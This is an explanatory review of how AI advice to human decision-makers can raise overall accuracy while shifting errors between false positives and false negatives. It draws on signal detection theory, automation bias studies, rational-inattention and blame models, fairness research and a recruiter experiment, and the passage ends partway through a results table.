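# Human-AI collaboration and bias: how machine advice can raise overall accuracy while increasing specific errors such as false positives

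## Two kinds of error and how advice can change them

In human-AI decision-making, a machine produces an output about a case, such as a score, label or recommended answer, and a person makes the decision. Radiologists read scans that software has already marked up, judges see a risk score before they decide whom to release, and office workers correct text that a language model drafted. Researchers mostly judge human-AI decision-making by accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. But accuracy combines two kinds of mistake with very different consequences. In cancer screening, one is calling a healthy woman back for more tests, and the other is sending home a woman who has cancer. Machine advice can reduce the total number of mistakes while increasing one kind. An *error shift* is a change in the mix of mistakes, whatever happens to their total.

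### Counting the errors

In a yes-or-no decision, a *false positive* is a yes when the truth is no, and a *false negative* is a no when the truth is yes. Which mistake gets which name depends on what "yes" stands for, and this differs between studies. In breast screening, yes means suspected cancer. In an experiment on marking exam answers, it may mean "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that the marker accepted.

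*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that a person judges positive, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that a person judges negative. A sensitivity of 70% means a false negative rate of 30%, and a specificity of 95% means a false positive rate of 5%. Calculating the number of mistakes also requires the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly positive.

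Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are positive and 900 negative.

| | Person alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94% |
| False negatives (of 100) | 30 | 5 |
| False positives (of 900) | 45 | 54 |
| All errors | 75 | 59 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.1% |

Accuracy goes up, and false positives go up by a fifth. A single percentage point of specificity produces nine extra false positives because there are so many negative cases for it to act on. (The share of yeses that are wrong actually falls, from 45 of 115 to 54 of 149, or from 39% to 36%. So "more false positives" is true of the count and the rate here, and untrue of the chance that a given yes is mistaken.)

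The accuracy gain in this table depends on the base rate. If only 10 cases in 1,000 were positive, with the same sensitivities and specificities, the person alone would make about 53 errors and the person with advice about 60, so the advice would lower accuracy. Accuracy is the same with and without advice at a base rate of just under 4%.

### Ability and threshold

The extra false positives could have two causes. The advice might have changed how well the person tells positive cases from negative ones, or it might have changed the *decision threshold*, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the person says yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies the theory to people who work with alarms and alerts.

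The evidence in each case can be modeled as a single number. The numbers for negative cases form a bell curve, and those for positive cases form a second bell curve further to the right that overlaps the first. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. Every number above a threshold gets a yes, so lowering the threshold produces more true positives and more false positives. False positives and false negatives can both fall only if d′ grows. Many authors also call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because the word ordinarily means the share of positive cases that get a yes, and a person can raise that to 100% by saying yes to every case.

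The ability to tell cases apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold for saying yes is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Here H is the share of positives that get a yes, F is the false positive rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means reluctance to say yes. In the invented example, the person alone has a d′ of about 2.17 and a c of 0.56. With advice, d′ is 3.20 and c is −0.05, so the person became much better at telling cases apart and lost a marked reluctance to say yes. Had d′ risen while c stayed at 0.56, there would have been about 15 false negatives and 14 false positives, so the whole increase in false positives comes from the lower threshold. Compared with that case, lowering the threshold avoided 10 false negatives but added 40 false positives, which is worthwhile only if a false negative is more than four times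 as bad as a false positive.

Advice can also shift the threshold without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were set to be right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold c was 0.19 lower than in the control group when people saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower when they also saw an explanation. With the tools alone, it stayed close to the control group's. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. However, people were strongly reluctant to say yes at baseline (c was about 1.16), so the recommendations seem to have moved them towards neutral and not beyond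 it. Benk and Miller's further claim that experts are just as susceptible goes beyond their evidence, because the participants were lay people from an online panel.

In any case a lower threshold is not a mistake by itself. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard formula for the best one. Say yes when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a positive case as from a negative one, where

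β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative),

with each cost measured against the value of getting that case right. Rare positives push the threshold up, and costly misses push it down. An alert from a decent aid makes a positive more probable in the case at hand, so it *should* lower the threshold, and the absence of an alert should raise it. In one worked case, where a false positive costs half as much as a miss and the person and the aid are equally able, the best cut-off is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 when no alert comes. Trouble starts when the gap between those last two does not fit the quality of the aid. If it is too wide for a weak aid, the pair can do worse than the person alone. If it is too narrow for a strong aid, they do worse than the aid alone.

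### Four routes from advice to errors

Advice can add information, replace checking, pass on the machine's own errors, and change the consequences of each mistake for the person who decides. Only the first fits easily into Meyer and Kuchar's calculation, which rests on three assumptions that real users can violate: the person's information and the aid's are uncorrelated, an alert does not change the person's own evidence, and the consequences of each outcome do not depend on the aid's output.

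Where advice adds information, d′ rises and both errors can fall, though the gains are often modest. If a person and a yes/no aid each have a d′ of 1, the best possible combined d′ is about 1.3. With an aid half as good as the person, it is only 1.08. The gain is smaller still when the person and the aid share evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model evidence as a collection of cues and measure what share of the AI's cues the person already holds. If that share is half, only half of the advice is new to the person. Still, advice can improve detection without raising the false positive rate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women, where a yes was a recall for suspected cancer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard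 reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

Advice replaces checking when people look less carefully because an answer is already on the screen. *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes the classic demonstration, in which the psychologist Linda Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, pressing the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

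Students got 88.67 events right on average with the aid and 83.68 without it. But students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. If responding to an event counts as a yes, a missed event is a false negative. Following a wrong instruction is a false positive if no response was needed; otherwise it is pressing the wrong button. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right when the prompt was correct, about 2 fewer when there was no prompt, and about 4 fewer when the instruction was wrong, for a net gain of 5.

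Blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation for why the students followed instructions that a perfectly reliable gauge contradicted, because they estimated the aid's reliability at around 82% when it was 94%. Skitka then ran scenario studies that presented the computer's reading and the gauges' reading side by side, with the reliability of each stated. People showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the flight task had stopped looking for the other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. Formal models of attention address what people gain and lose by looking.

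A person who checks a case can still miss the machine's errors. If the same feature of the case misleads both, the person's check will seem to confirm the machine's wrong answer. Kong and colleagues call the underlying mistake correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent and counting the shared part twice. In their model, a more capable AI can make a person who does this *less* accurate, because it supplies more evidence to double-count.

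Missing checks and inherited errors both shift a person's mistakes towards the kind the machine makes. Suppose the person in the table, who makes 30 false negatives and 45 false positives alone, adopts a machine's output unread in a random half of the cases. If the machine has 98% sensitivity and 93% specificity, so that it leans towards yes, she ends up with 16 false negatives and 54 false positives. If it has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, she ends up with 35 false negatives and 27 false positives. Her total errors fall from 75 to 70 with the first machine and to 62 with the second, but the same inattention increases her false positives in the first case and her false negatives in the second. Someone who accepts every output takes on the machine's error rates. Someone who checks can do better than this random mixture if her own evidence exposes some of the machine's mistakes and she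 acts on it.

The last way advice can change errors is by changing how much each outcome matters to the person deciding, even when the evidence stays the same. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) derives the best threshold from the value that person places on each of the four possible outcomes. A doctor may have to explain herself if she wrongly overrules an alarm but has an excuse if she follows a false one, so she has a reason to follow alarms that is unrelated to the patient.

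Skitka's scenarios support one part of this account, that the costs of errors move people's thresholds. In one, 61 students imagined running a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed, and a "yes" meant an emergency shutdown. They leaned more strongly towards shutting down when failing to act could release radioactivity, regardless of how reliable the source of the warning was. In another, about a possible engine fault, people were less willing to stop the car in a dangerous neighbourhood. These choices were hypothetical, and Skitka set the costs directly, so the scenarios don't show how far advice changes those costs. Deciding how to weigh one kind of error against the other is a separate problem for anyone who deploys such a system.

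### Advice before a decision, review after it

So far the machine has given *advice*, meaning that its output comes before the person decides. In *review*, the person decides first, and a machine then checks the decision and may overturn it, as ball-tracking cameras do in tennis. Review cannot inform the original decision or suggest a wrong answer to the person making it. It can change how bad a mistake is for the person who makes it, because a mistake that a machine exposes in front of a crowd may hurt more than one nobody would have noticed. People might also put in less effort if they expect to be corrected. A shift in errors under review therefore needs a different explanation from one under advice.

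When people review a machine's draft, the machine's answer comes first and works as advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures taken from company reports. They distinguish *undercorrection*, which is leaving a wrong suggestion unchanged, from *overcorrection*, which is changing a correct one.

Some experiments ask for a first answer, then show the advice and allow a revision, so that researchers can see every change of mind. For cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often the person accepts correct advice (a "hit") and incorrect advice (a "false alarm"). These labels depend on whether the advice was correct, so someone who follows wrong advice and changes a correct "yes" to "no" commits a false alarm in this sense but a false negative in the ordinary sense.

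### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit Kathleen Mosier and colleagues including Skitka with naming it and dividing it into omission errors (missing what the automation failed to flag) and commission errors (following it when it is wrong). Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley placed it in a wider scheme of "misuse" and "disuse", which roughly mean relying on automation too much and relying on it too little.

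In medicine, automation bias can lean towards no, although the term suggests a lean towards yes because it was first applied to alarms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who stop looking for confirming evidence once they have a machine's guidance. This effect is reportedly strongest when the machine says a case is normal, so it is likely to cause false negatives. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld its output on some cases from clinicians deciding whether to treat. Withholding reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, meaning wrong decisions not to treat.

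People also show the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that statistical formulas beat human judges, who nonetheless went on trusting themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reluctance its current name and suggested a plausible cause. In the paper's first study, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some saw how their own forecasts fared, and others saw both or neither. Then everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. People who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose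 confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human being after the same mistake. The task was to forecast a percentile, so it had no false positives or negatives. In a yes/no task, though, someone who rejects correct advice keeps the false positive or false negative she would have made alone.

People can benefit greatly from AI advice even when they trust it too little. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, a dataset of 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational user would. Multiple-choice answers are simply right or wrong, so these data do not separate the two kinds of error. Full trust would not always be better. In the model, a person who double-counts shared evidence can gain by discounting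 the AI somewhat, because the two mistakes partly cancel out.

Tests of how well people use advice therefore need to count both kinds of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a threshold for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If a test awards points only for catching errors, people can pass it by objecting to everything. The paper proposes mixing true but surprising statements with the false ones and subtracting points when people change the true ones.

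## What theory predicts when a machine supplies free information

The students in Skitka's flight simulator stopped looking at gauges that would have corrected them. Whether that was foolish depends on how much effort looking took. In the theory of *rational inattention*, introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, people choose how much to find out about a case and stop when learning more isn't worth the effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies the theory to a person who gets accurate information from a machine for free. In this model, the person's overall accuracy always rises, but she may make more false positives. The machine never errs in the model, so its mistakes can't explain the increase.

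### A machine that reads half the evidence

Each case is either good or bad. The person says "yes" to a case they judge good, so a false positive is a "yes" to a bad case. There are two sources of information, each positive or negative, and a case is good only if both are positive. The model is abstract, but it could describe a bank officer deciding whether a loan is sound, which requires both healthy accounts and a workable business plan. The machine reads the accounts perfectly and gives her the result for free, but it can't read the business plan.

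A negative reading settles the matter, because a loan with bad accounts is never sound. A positive reading leaves the question open but makes a sound loan more likely. If μ is her belief that the loan is sound before any reading, her belief after a positive one is

μ⁺ = μ / (probability of a positive reading).

If 40% of loans are sound and half of all applicants have healthy accounts, a positive reading raises her belief from 0.4 to 0.8.

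She can then investigate further in any way she likes, thoroughly or superficially. The model measures her uncertainty by its entropy, H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), which is zero when she is certain and peaks at 0.693 when the odds are even. A right answer earns her 1 and a wrong one nothing. To account for the attention that investigating takes, the model subtracts λ from her payoff for every unit of entropy the investigation removes on average.

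Suppose λ is 1 and the odds are even. Making certain would cost her 0.693 and raise her chance of being right from 50% to 100%, a gain of only 0.5, so she won't do it. A brief look is still worth having, because near even odds her belief can move a fair distance before much entropy has gone. The best plan turns out to depend on two belief thresholds:

lower = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)  and  upper = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1).

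The decision-maker says no without investigating if her initial belief is below the lower threshold, and yes if it is above the upper one. In between, she investigates until her belief reaches one of the thresholds, then gives the corresponding answer. With λ = 1, the thresholds are 0.269 and 0.731. If attention takes more effort, both move towards 0.5 and she decides more cases without investigating.

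Whenever she investigates, she ends up 73.1% sure and is right 73.1% of the time, whatever her starting belief. Her starting belief determines only how her mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives. She says yes to a share (μ − lower) / (upper − lower) of loans, and both her yes and no decisions are wrong 26.9% of the time. If her starting belief is 0.4, she says yes to 28.4% of loans, so 7.6% of all loans are false positives and 19.3% are false negatives.

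### Three worked cases

The table applies these formulas with λ = 1. Each cell shows the value for the person alone, then with the machine. The error figures are shares of *all* cases, not false positive and false negative rates.

| Belief before and after a positive reading | 0.4, then 0.8 | 0.6, then 0.8 | 0.2, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.1% → 90.0% | 73.1% → 85.0% | 80.0% → 89.2% |
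| False positives | 7.6% → 10.0% | 19.3% → 15.0% | 0% → 5.4% |
| False negatives | 19.3% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Cost of attention | 0.09 → 0 | 0.09 → 0 | 0 → 0.04 |

In the first case the machine finds bad accounts in half the applications, and the officer correctly turns all of those down. For the other half, she believes each loan has a 0.8 probability of being sound. That is above the upper threshold, so she approves them all without opening the business plan, and a fifth of them are unsound. Without the machine, she would have given every application some attention. Her false positive rate, the share of unsound loans she approves, rises from 12.7% to 16.7%. Yet, as in the earlier invented example, the share of her approvals that are wrong falls, from 26.9% to 20%.

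False positives fall in the second case because the officer was already generous. Someone who starts at 0.6 approves 72% of loans by herself, and the machine's negative readings remove many bad ones from that pile. Boyacı and colleagues work out where the effect changes sign. If a positive reading takes her past the upper threshold, and she would have investigated alone, false positives increase only when her starting belief is below

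1 / [e^(2/λ) + e^(1/λ) − (e^(2/λ) − 1)/μ⁺].

For λ = 1 and μ⁺ = 0.8 this comes to about 0.47. If the reading leaves her between the thresholds, so that she still investigates, false positives always increase. False negatives never increase in this version of the model, because a case with a negative reading is never good. This asymmetry comes from what the machine reads. If the machine could confirm a good case but never rule one out, the effects on false positives and false negatives would be reversed.

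In the third case, the officer working alone thinks good loans are so rare that she rejects everything and makes no effort to investigate. A positive reading from the machine raises her estimate to even odds, which makes the business plan worth examining. So a perfectly accurate machine increases her work and leads her to make false positives, which she never made before. The increase in effort is the opposite of what Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model of falling effort leads one to expect. It happens when attention is difficult, for instance under time pressure. If λ is halved to 0.5, the same officer investigates some loans even without the machine, and having it very slightly reduces her total effort (from 0.068 to 0.066).

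Accuracy must rise because of how it varies with the person's belief. Plotted against that belief, accuracy falls from 100% at zero to 73.1% at the lower threshold, stays flat until the upper threshold, and then climbs back to 100%. The machine replaces her starting belief with two possible beliefs, zero and μ⁺, whose average is the belief she started with. Because the curve never bends downwards, the average accuracy at those two beliefs is never below the accuracy at her starting belief.

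### What the accuracy result depends on

That argument assumes that the reader updates her beliefs correctly, knows exactly how reliable the machine is, and can design whatever investigation suits her. The paper's electronic companion relaxes several of these assumptions, and some of the results are less reassuring than others.

Boyacı and colleagues model mistrust by letting a person move only part of the way from her starting belief to the belief that the machine's reading warrants. Accuracy still rises at every level of trust, and false positives can still increase. False negatives can now increase too, if she strongly expects a good case and a negative reading only partly convinces her. But these results are all calculated from the distrustful person's own beliefs. If the machine really is perfect, every case with a negative reading is bad, so rejecting one cannot be a false negative,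 and the extra false negatives are ones she wrongly thinks she is making.

When the machine makes mistakes, its advice can increase one kind of error even as overall accuracy rises. Suppose 80% of cases are good and the machine misreads 10% of good cases and 10% of bad ones, with λ still at 1. Alone, the person says yes to everything, which produces false positives in 20% of cases and no false negatives. With the machine, a negative reading lowers her belief that the case is good to 0.31, so she looks briefly and mostly says no. Her false positives fall to 2.6% of all cases, her false negatives rise to 6.4%, and her accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. An imperfect machine can therefore shift errors toward false positives or false negatives, depending largely on which answer the person would have given by default. Her accuracy doesn't fall because she knows the machine's error rates. If she didn't,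 it easily could. For example, someone who faces even odds and gets 73.1% right alone will get only 60% right if she treats a 60% accurate machine as infallible.

The machine can increase false positives when identifying bad cases matters more than identifying good ones. The basic model treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Under that assumption, if λ = 1 and a positive reading raises the person's belief that a case is good from 0.5 to 0.8, the machine slightly reduces false positives, from 13.4% to 12.5% of all cases. But if identifying a bad case is worth one and a half times as much as identifying a good one, the machine raises false positives from 5.4% to 8.8%. With these stakes, the person is much more careful about saying yes when working alone, and the machine reduces that caution. Boyacı and colleagues find more generally that the more it matters to catch bad cases, the wider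 the range of situations in which the machine adds false positives.

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a machine's advice can improve a person's decisions while lowering her accuracy. In an invented example, a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, so saying yes is worthwhile whenever she believes the probability that a case is good is above 0.2. She has no time to investigate. Only 15% of cases are good, so alone she says no to all of them and is right 85% of the time. The machine gives a positive reading in 60% of cases, which raises her belief to 0.25, so she says yes to all of those. Her accuracy drops to 55%, but she is still better off because the weighted harm from her mistakes falls from 0.60 to 0.45 per case. Theory guarantees only that free information won't lower the expected value of her decisions, and her accuracy can rise or fall.

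Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this guarantee for every problem with two possible states of the world. It holds for any set of actions and payoffs and for a family of attention costs that includes the entropy cost. Boyacı and colleagues' result on accuracy is a special case. The guarantee can fail when there are more than two states, as there are in many real decisions.

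In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides which patients to treat. Of these patients, 10% are severe cases who would gain 3 from treatment, 30% are low-risk cases who would gain 1, and 60% would lose 3. Without AI, the doctor investigates everyone to some degree and treats 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the low-risk ones and 1.4% of those whom treatment would harm (calculated from the published figures). With an AI system that flags every severe case and nobody else, she treats the flagged patients. The odds that any other patient would benefit are now too low to justify further tests, so she treats none of them.

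The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. If yes means treating, and the right answer is yes for anyone who would benefit, false positives fall from 0.9% of all cases to zero, while false negatives rise from 18.1% to 30%. Her accuracy drops from 81% to 70%. Perfectly accurate advice has therefore made a perfectly rational doctor's decisions worse and shifted her errors towards *no*. The doctor herself is better off, because she used to spend 0.244 on attention and now spends nothing, which raises her net payoff from 0.120 to 0.300. Her decisions get worse without anyone being biased, because she pays for the tests while the patients bear the consequences of skipping them.

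It is unclear how common such failures would be in practice. When the task is to put the right label on a case, Chen and colleagues show that the guarantee holds under entropy costs as long as every correct label is worth the same, however many labels there are. It also holds with three labels and unequal stakes. With four labels and unequal stakes, it can fail. In their example, a triage task with three urgent categories worth 30 each and a routine one worth 5, the AI's advice draws attention towards the routine category and lowers the value of decisions by only about 0.6%.

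In any setting where some advice is harmful, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that lowers the quality of decisions before raising it. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower the quality of decisions, because a person who understands a summary at a glance may skip the evidence behind it.

A third possible answer can also change which errors rise. Boyacı and colleagues add an "inconclusive" verdict, which is correct when the two sources disagree. Suppose a fifth of cases are good, a fifth are bad, the rest are inconclusive, and λ is 1. Alone, the person calls everything inconclusive and is right 60% of the time, with no false positives or false negatives. With the machine, she is right 73.1% of the time, but false positives and false negatives each rise to 3.8% of all cases. Accuracy still improves because wrong "inconclusive" verdicts fall from 40% to 19% of all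 cases. In a yes-or-no task, false positives and false negatives can't both increase while accuracy improves.

The most serious challenge may be to the assumption that the person can investigate however she likes. A radiologist, for example, can't order part of a scan. Boyacı and colleagues consider a person who can only buy standard tests, each right 70% of the time and each costing 0.1. At even odds she buys one test and is right 70% of the time. If a positive reading from the machine raises her belief to 0.6, a test is no longer worth buying, so she says yes without one. The machine reads positive in 5/6 of cases and its negative readings are always right, so her accuracy falls to 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1, or 66.7%. False positives more than double, from 15% of all cases to 33%, while false negatives fall from 15% to zero.

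At exactly 0.6 she is indifferent about the test, but the conclusion holds for any reading that raises her belief to between 0.6 and 0.625. Boyacı and colleagues treat this result as a reason to reject the model of standard tests, because they find it implausible that free and accurate information should make someone less accurate. The treatment example gives grounds to doubt that judgment, since there the same thing happens to a reader with complete freedom. It seems safer to say that accuracy rises when the question has two answers, the reader understands the machine, and her ways of checking are flexible. Experiments are needed to find out how close real readers come to meeting these conditions and to estimate λ, which can't be inferred from a person's job description.

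### Recommendations that are costly to defy

In all these models, the machine changes what the person believes and hence whether she looks. It could also change how much a mistake would hurt her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this possibility in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The person in their model has ample attention and her own evidence, and she understands the machine's evidence. But the recommendation acts as a default, and being wrong after rejecting it hurts more than being wrong after following it.

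Their main example is a judge who can jail a defendant or release him before trial. Let a yes mean jail, so that a false positive is jailing someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime, and a false negative is releasing someone who then offends or disappears. For a judge who ignores blame, Meyer and Kuchar's best threshold, restated as a level of risk, is

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

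If the algorithm recommends jail, the judge also faces a personal penalty Δ for a release that goes wrong, which she adds to the denominator. If she gives each error a weight of 1 and there is no penalty, she jails above a risk of 50%. With a penalty of 2, she jails above 25%. Her estimate of the risk already includes the algorithm's information, so the penalty moves her further toward jail than the evidence justifies.

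McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a penalty. The first is institutional, as with the doctor who may have to explain why she overruled an alarm. A judge who jails a harmless man is especially safe from blame, because nobody sees what the man would have done if released. The second is psychological. If people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more than gains, a recommendation that serves as the reference point produces this kind of penalty even without an auditor or court.

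In a simple case, the judge's evidence and the machine's are independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends jail if its number is above one half. Jailing someone who would not offend harms society as much as releasing someone who would.

| Share of all cases | Judge alone | Advice, no penalty | Advice, very large penalty |
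|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (jailed, would have behaved) | 12.5% | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| False negatives (released, offends) | 12.5% | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| All errors | 25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |

Advice without a penalty halves both errors. A judge who fears the penalty above all else never overrules a recommendation to jail, so she ignores her own evidence in half the cases. She makes fewer mistakes overall than she would alone, but she jails more people wrongly. In this example, false positives exceed her unaided level only if the penalty, Δ, is at least about five and a half times the loss from an ordinary mistake. With a smaller penalty, she makes fewer errors of both kinds than she would alone, but still jails more people wrongly than she would with penalty-free advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings, any recommendation does more harm than none.

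Inattention and fear of blame can produce the same table of errors, so counting mistakes can't distinguish them. But they respond differently to changes in the workplace. An inattentive officer would use the business plan if somebody summarised it for her, whereas a judge who fears blame already knows the defendant is probably harmless and jails him anyway. Making the information easier to check should therefore improve the officer's decisions but not the judge's. Changing who is held responsible for mistakes should improve the judge's decisions immediately. Skitka's side-by-side scenarios point to inattention in her flight task, but they provide little evidence about courtrooms or tennis.

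In the blame model, the best advice is generally not the decision the algorithm would make if it were in charge. If people overreact to "jail", then under fairly mild conditions the algorithm should recommend jail somewhat less often than it otherwise would. A third output, "don't know", helps because it signals that the risk is intermediate and lets the judge use her own evidence without having to defy a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if this neutral output carries no penalty, some rule for giving advice will do at least as well as either the judge or the algorithm alone. When the machine supplies a risk score, withholding middling scores can also improve decisions, even though it removes information. If the judge faced no blame penalty, withholding those scores could only make her decisions worse.

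One experiment offers some support for designing advice around the person receiving it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), people played a game in which they decided whether to hire hypothetical applicants. The algorithm saw an applicant's personality type, and the player saw the role. Some players received simple recommendations that reflected the algorithm's best predictions, and others received "focused" ones, designed with assumptions about how people respond to advice. Players with the focused recommendations did better than those with the simple ones, and better than either the person or the algorithm alone. The experiment tested overall performance and doesn't establish that fear of defying the machine was the reason for the difference.

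### Fair algorithms and unfair decisions

Machine advice can also shift errors between groups of people, so that one group gets more of the false positives and another more of the false negatives. A common response is to keep group membership out of the algorithm. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* why this can backfire when a person makes the final decision.

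The decision-maker in the model estimates a quantity, such as a test score, for members of two groups. She begins with a belief about each group's average, and these beliefs may exaggerate the difference between the groups. The algorithm then gives her an average from past data, either pooled across both groups or specific to the person's group. If an organisation applied the algorithm's output directly, pooling would be the obvious way to treat people equally, because people who differed only in their group would get the same estimate.

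The person, however, can see the group for herself. In the simplest version of the model, she is equally unsure about both averages. A pooled figure then moves her estimates for both groups by the same amount, and the gap between them stays precisely as wide as it was in her head. The separate averages do bear on the gap. Her new gap is a weighted mix,

(1 − w) × the gap she believed in + w × the gap in the data,

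where w grows towards 1 as the data behind the averages increase. Suppose she thinks one group scores 10 points lower and there is no difference at all. With the pooled figure she goes on marking that group down by 10 points. With separate averages and a w of 0.8, she marks it down by 2. The blind algorithm is fairer on its own terms and leads to less fair decisions.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate test-takers' mathematics scores from their age, gender and education. Each participant also saw the average score of similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or for each separately. In the preliminary results, people who saw the combined average rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. With separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Participants did not generally rate women below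 men with the same profile, so outright prejudice doesn't seem to be the explanation. They misjudged how education and age relate to mathematical ability in women compared with men. This differs somewhat from the model, where the bias is a direct belief about the groups.

The result depends on the person exaggerating the difference. If she underestimated a real one, separate averages would widen the gap in her estimates. The experiment also measured a gap in estimated scores, not yes-or-no decisions, so it cannot show how false positives and false negatives changed. If someone used such estimates to admit everyone above a cut-off, with a yes meaning "qualified", marking one group down too far would produce more false negatives in that group, and marking the other up too far would produce more false positives there. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss both, because part of the error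 comes from the person's prior beliefs.

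## Experiments on how much effort people put into checking AI suggestions

Experimenters can't observe attention directly, so they estimate it by timing people, counting clicks and searches, and counting how often people correct or override the machine. Corrections and overrides are the hardest of these measures to interpret. People who check a case carefully may find nothing to correct, while others may override the machine without reading the case because they dislike machines.

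### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asks whether a more accurate AI can make recruiters worse at picking candidates. In his model, a candidate is good with probability p, and the AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores, and a parameter a sets how strongly. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows the score comes close to settling the matter. After seeing the score, the recruiter believes the candidate is good with probability

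p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)].

She can then decide on the score alone or give up an amount C to learn the truth. A right decision earns her 1, so checking is worthwhile only if her belief lies between C and 1 − C. Unlike the loan officer in Boyacı and colleagues' model, she must check fully or not at all.

Suppose half the candidates are good and C, the cost of a check, is 0.1. If the AI is no better than a coin toss, she checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If it is right 75% of the time, she checks 80% of candidates and gets 1.0% of decisions wrong. If it is right 85% of the time, she checks only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. If it is always right, she checks no one and makes no mistakes. When C is 0.3, however, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% reduces her mistakes from 9.0% to 7.1%. So in this model a better AI can increase her mistakes, but whether it does depends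 partly on C.

Dell'Acqua also proves that people in this model decide more accurately if they underrate the AI. This follows from the assumption that checking always gives the right answer, which is optimistic because the recruiters in his experiment who worked without AI were wrong about 28% of the time.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each one 44 job applications for a software post. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability. Recruiters had to choose every candidate above a certain level of that ability for an interview. They clicked to open sections of each application and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy. A quarter of the recruiters had no AI. The rest got recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about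 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and their instructions told them roughly how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for each AI are the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
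| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

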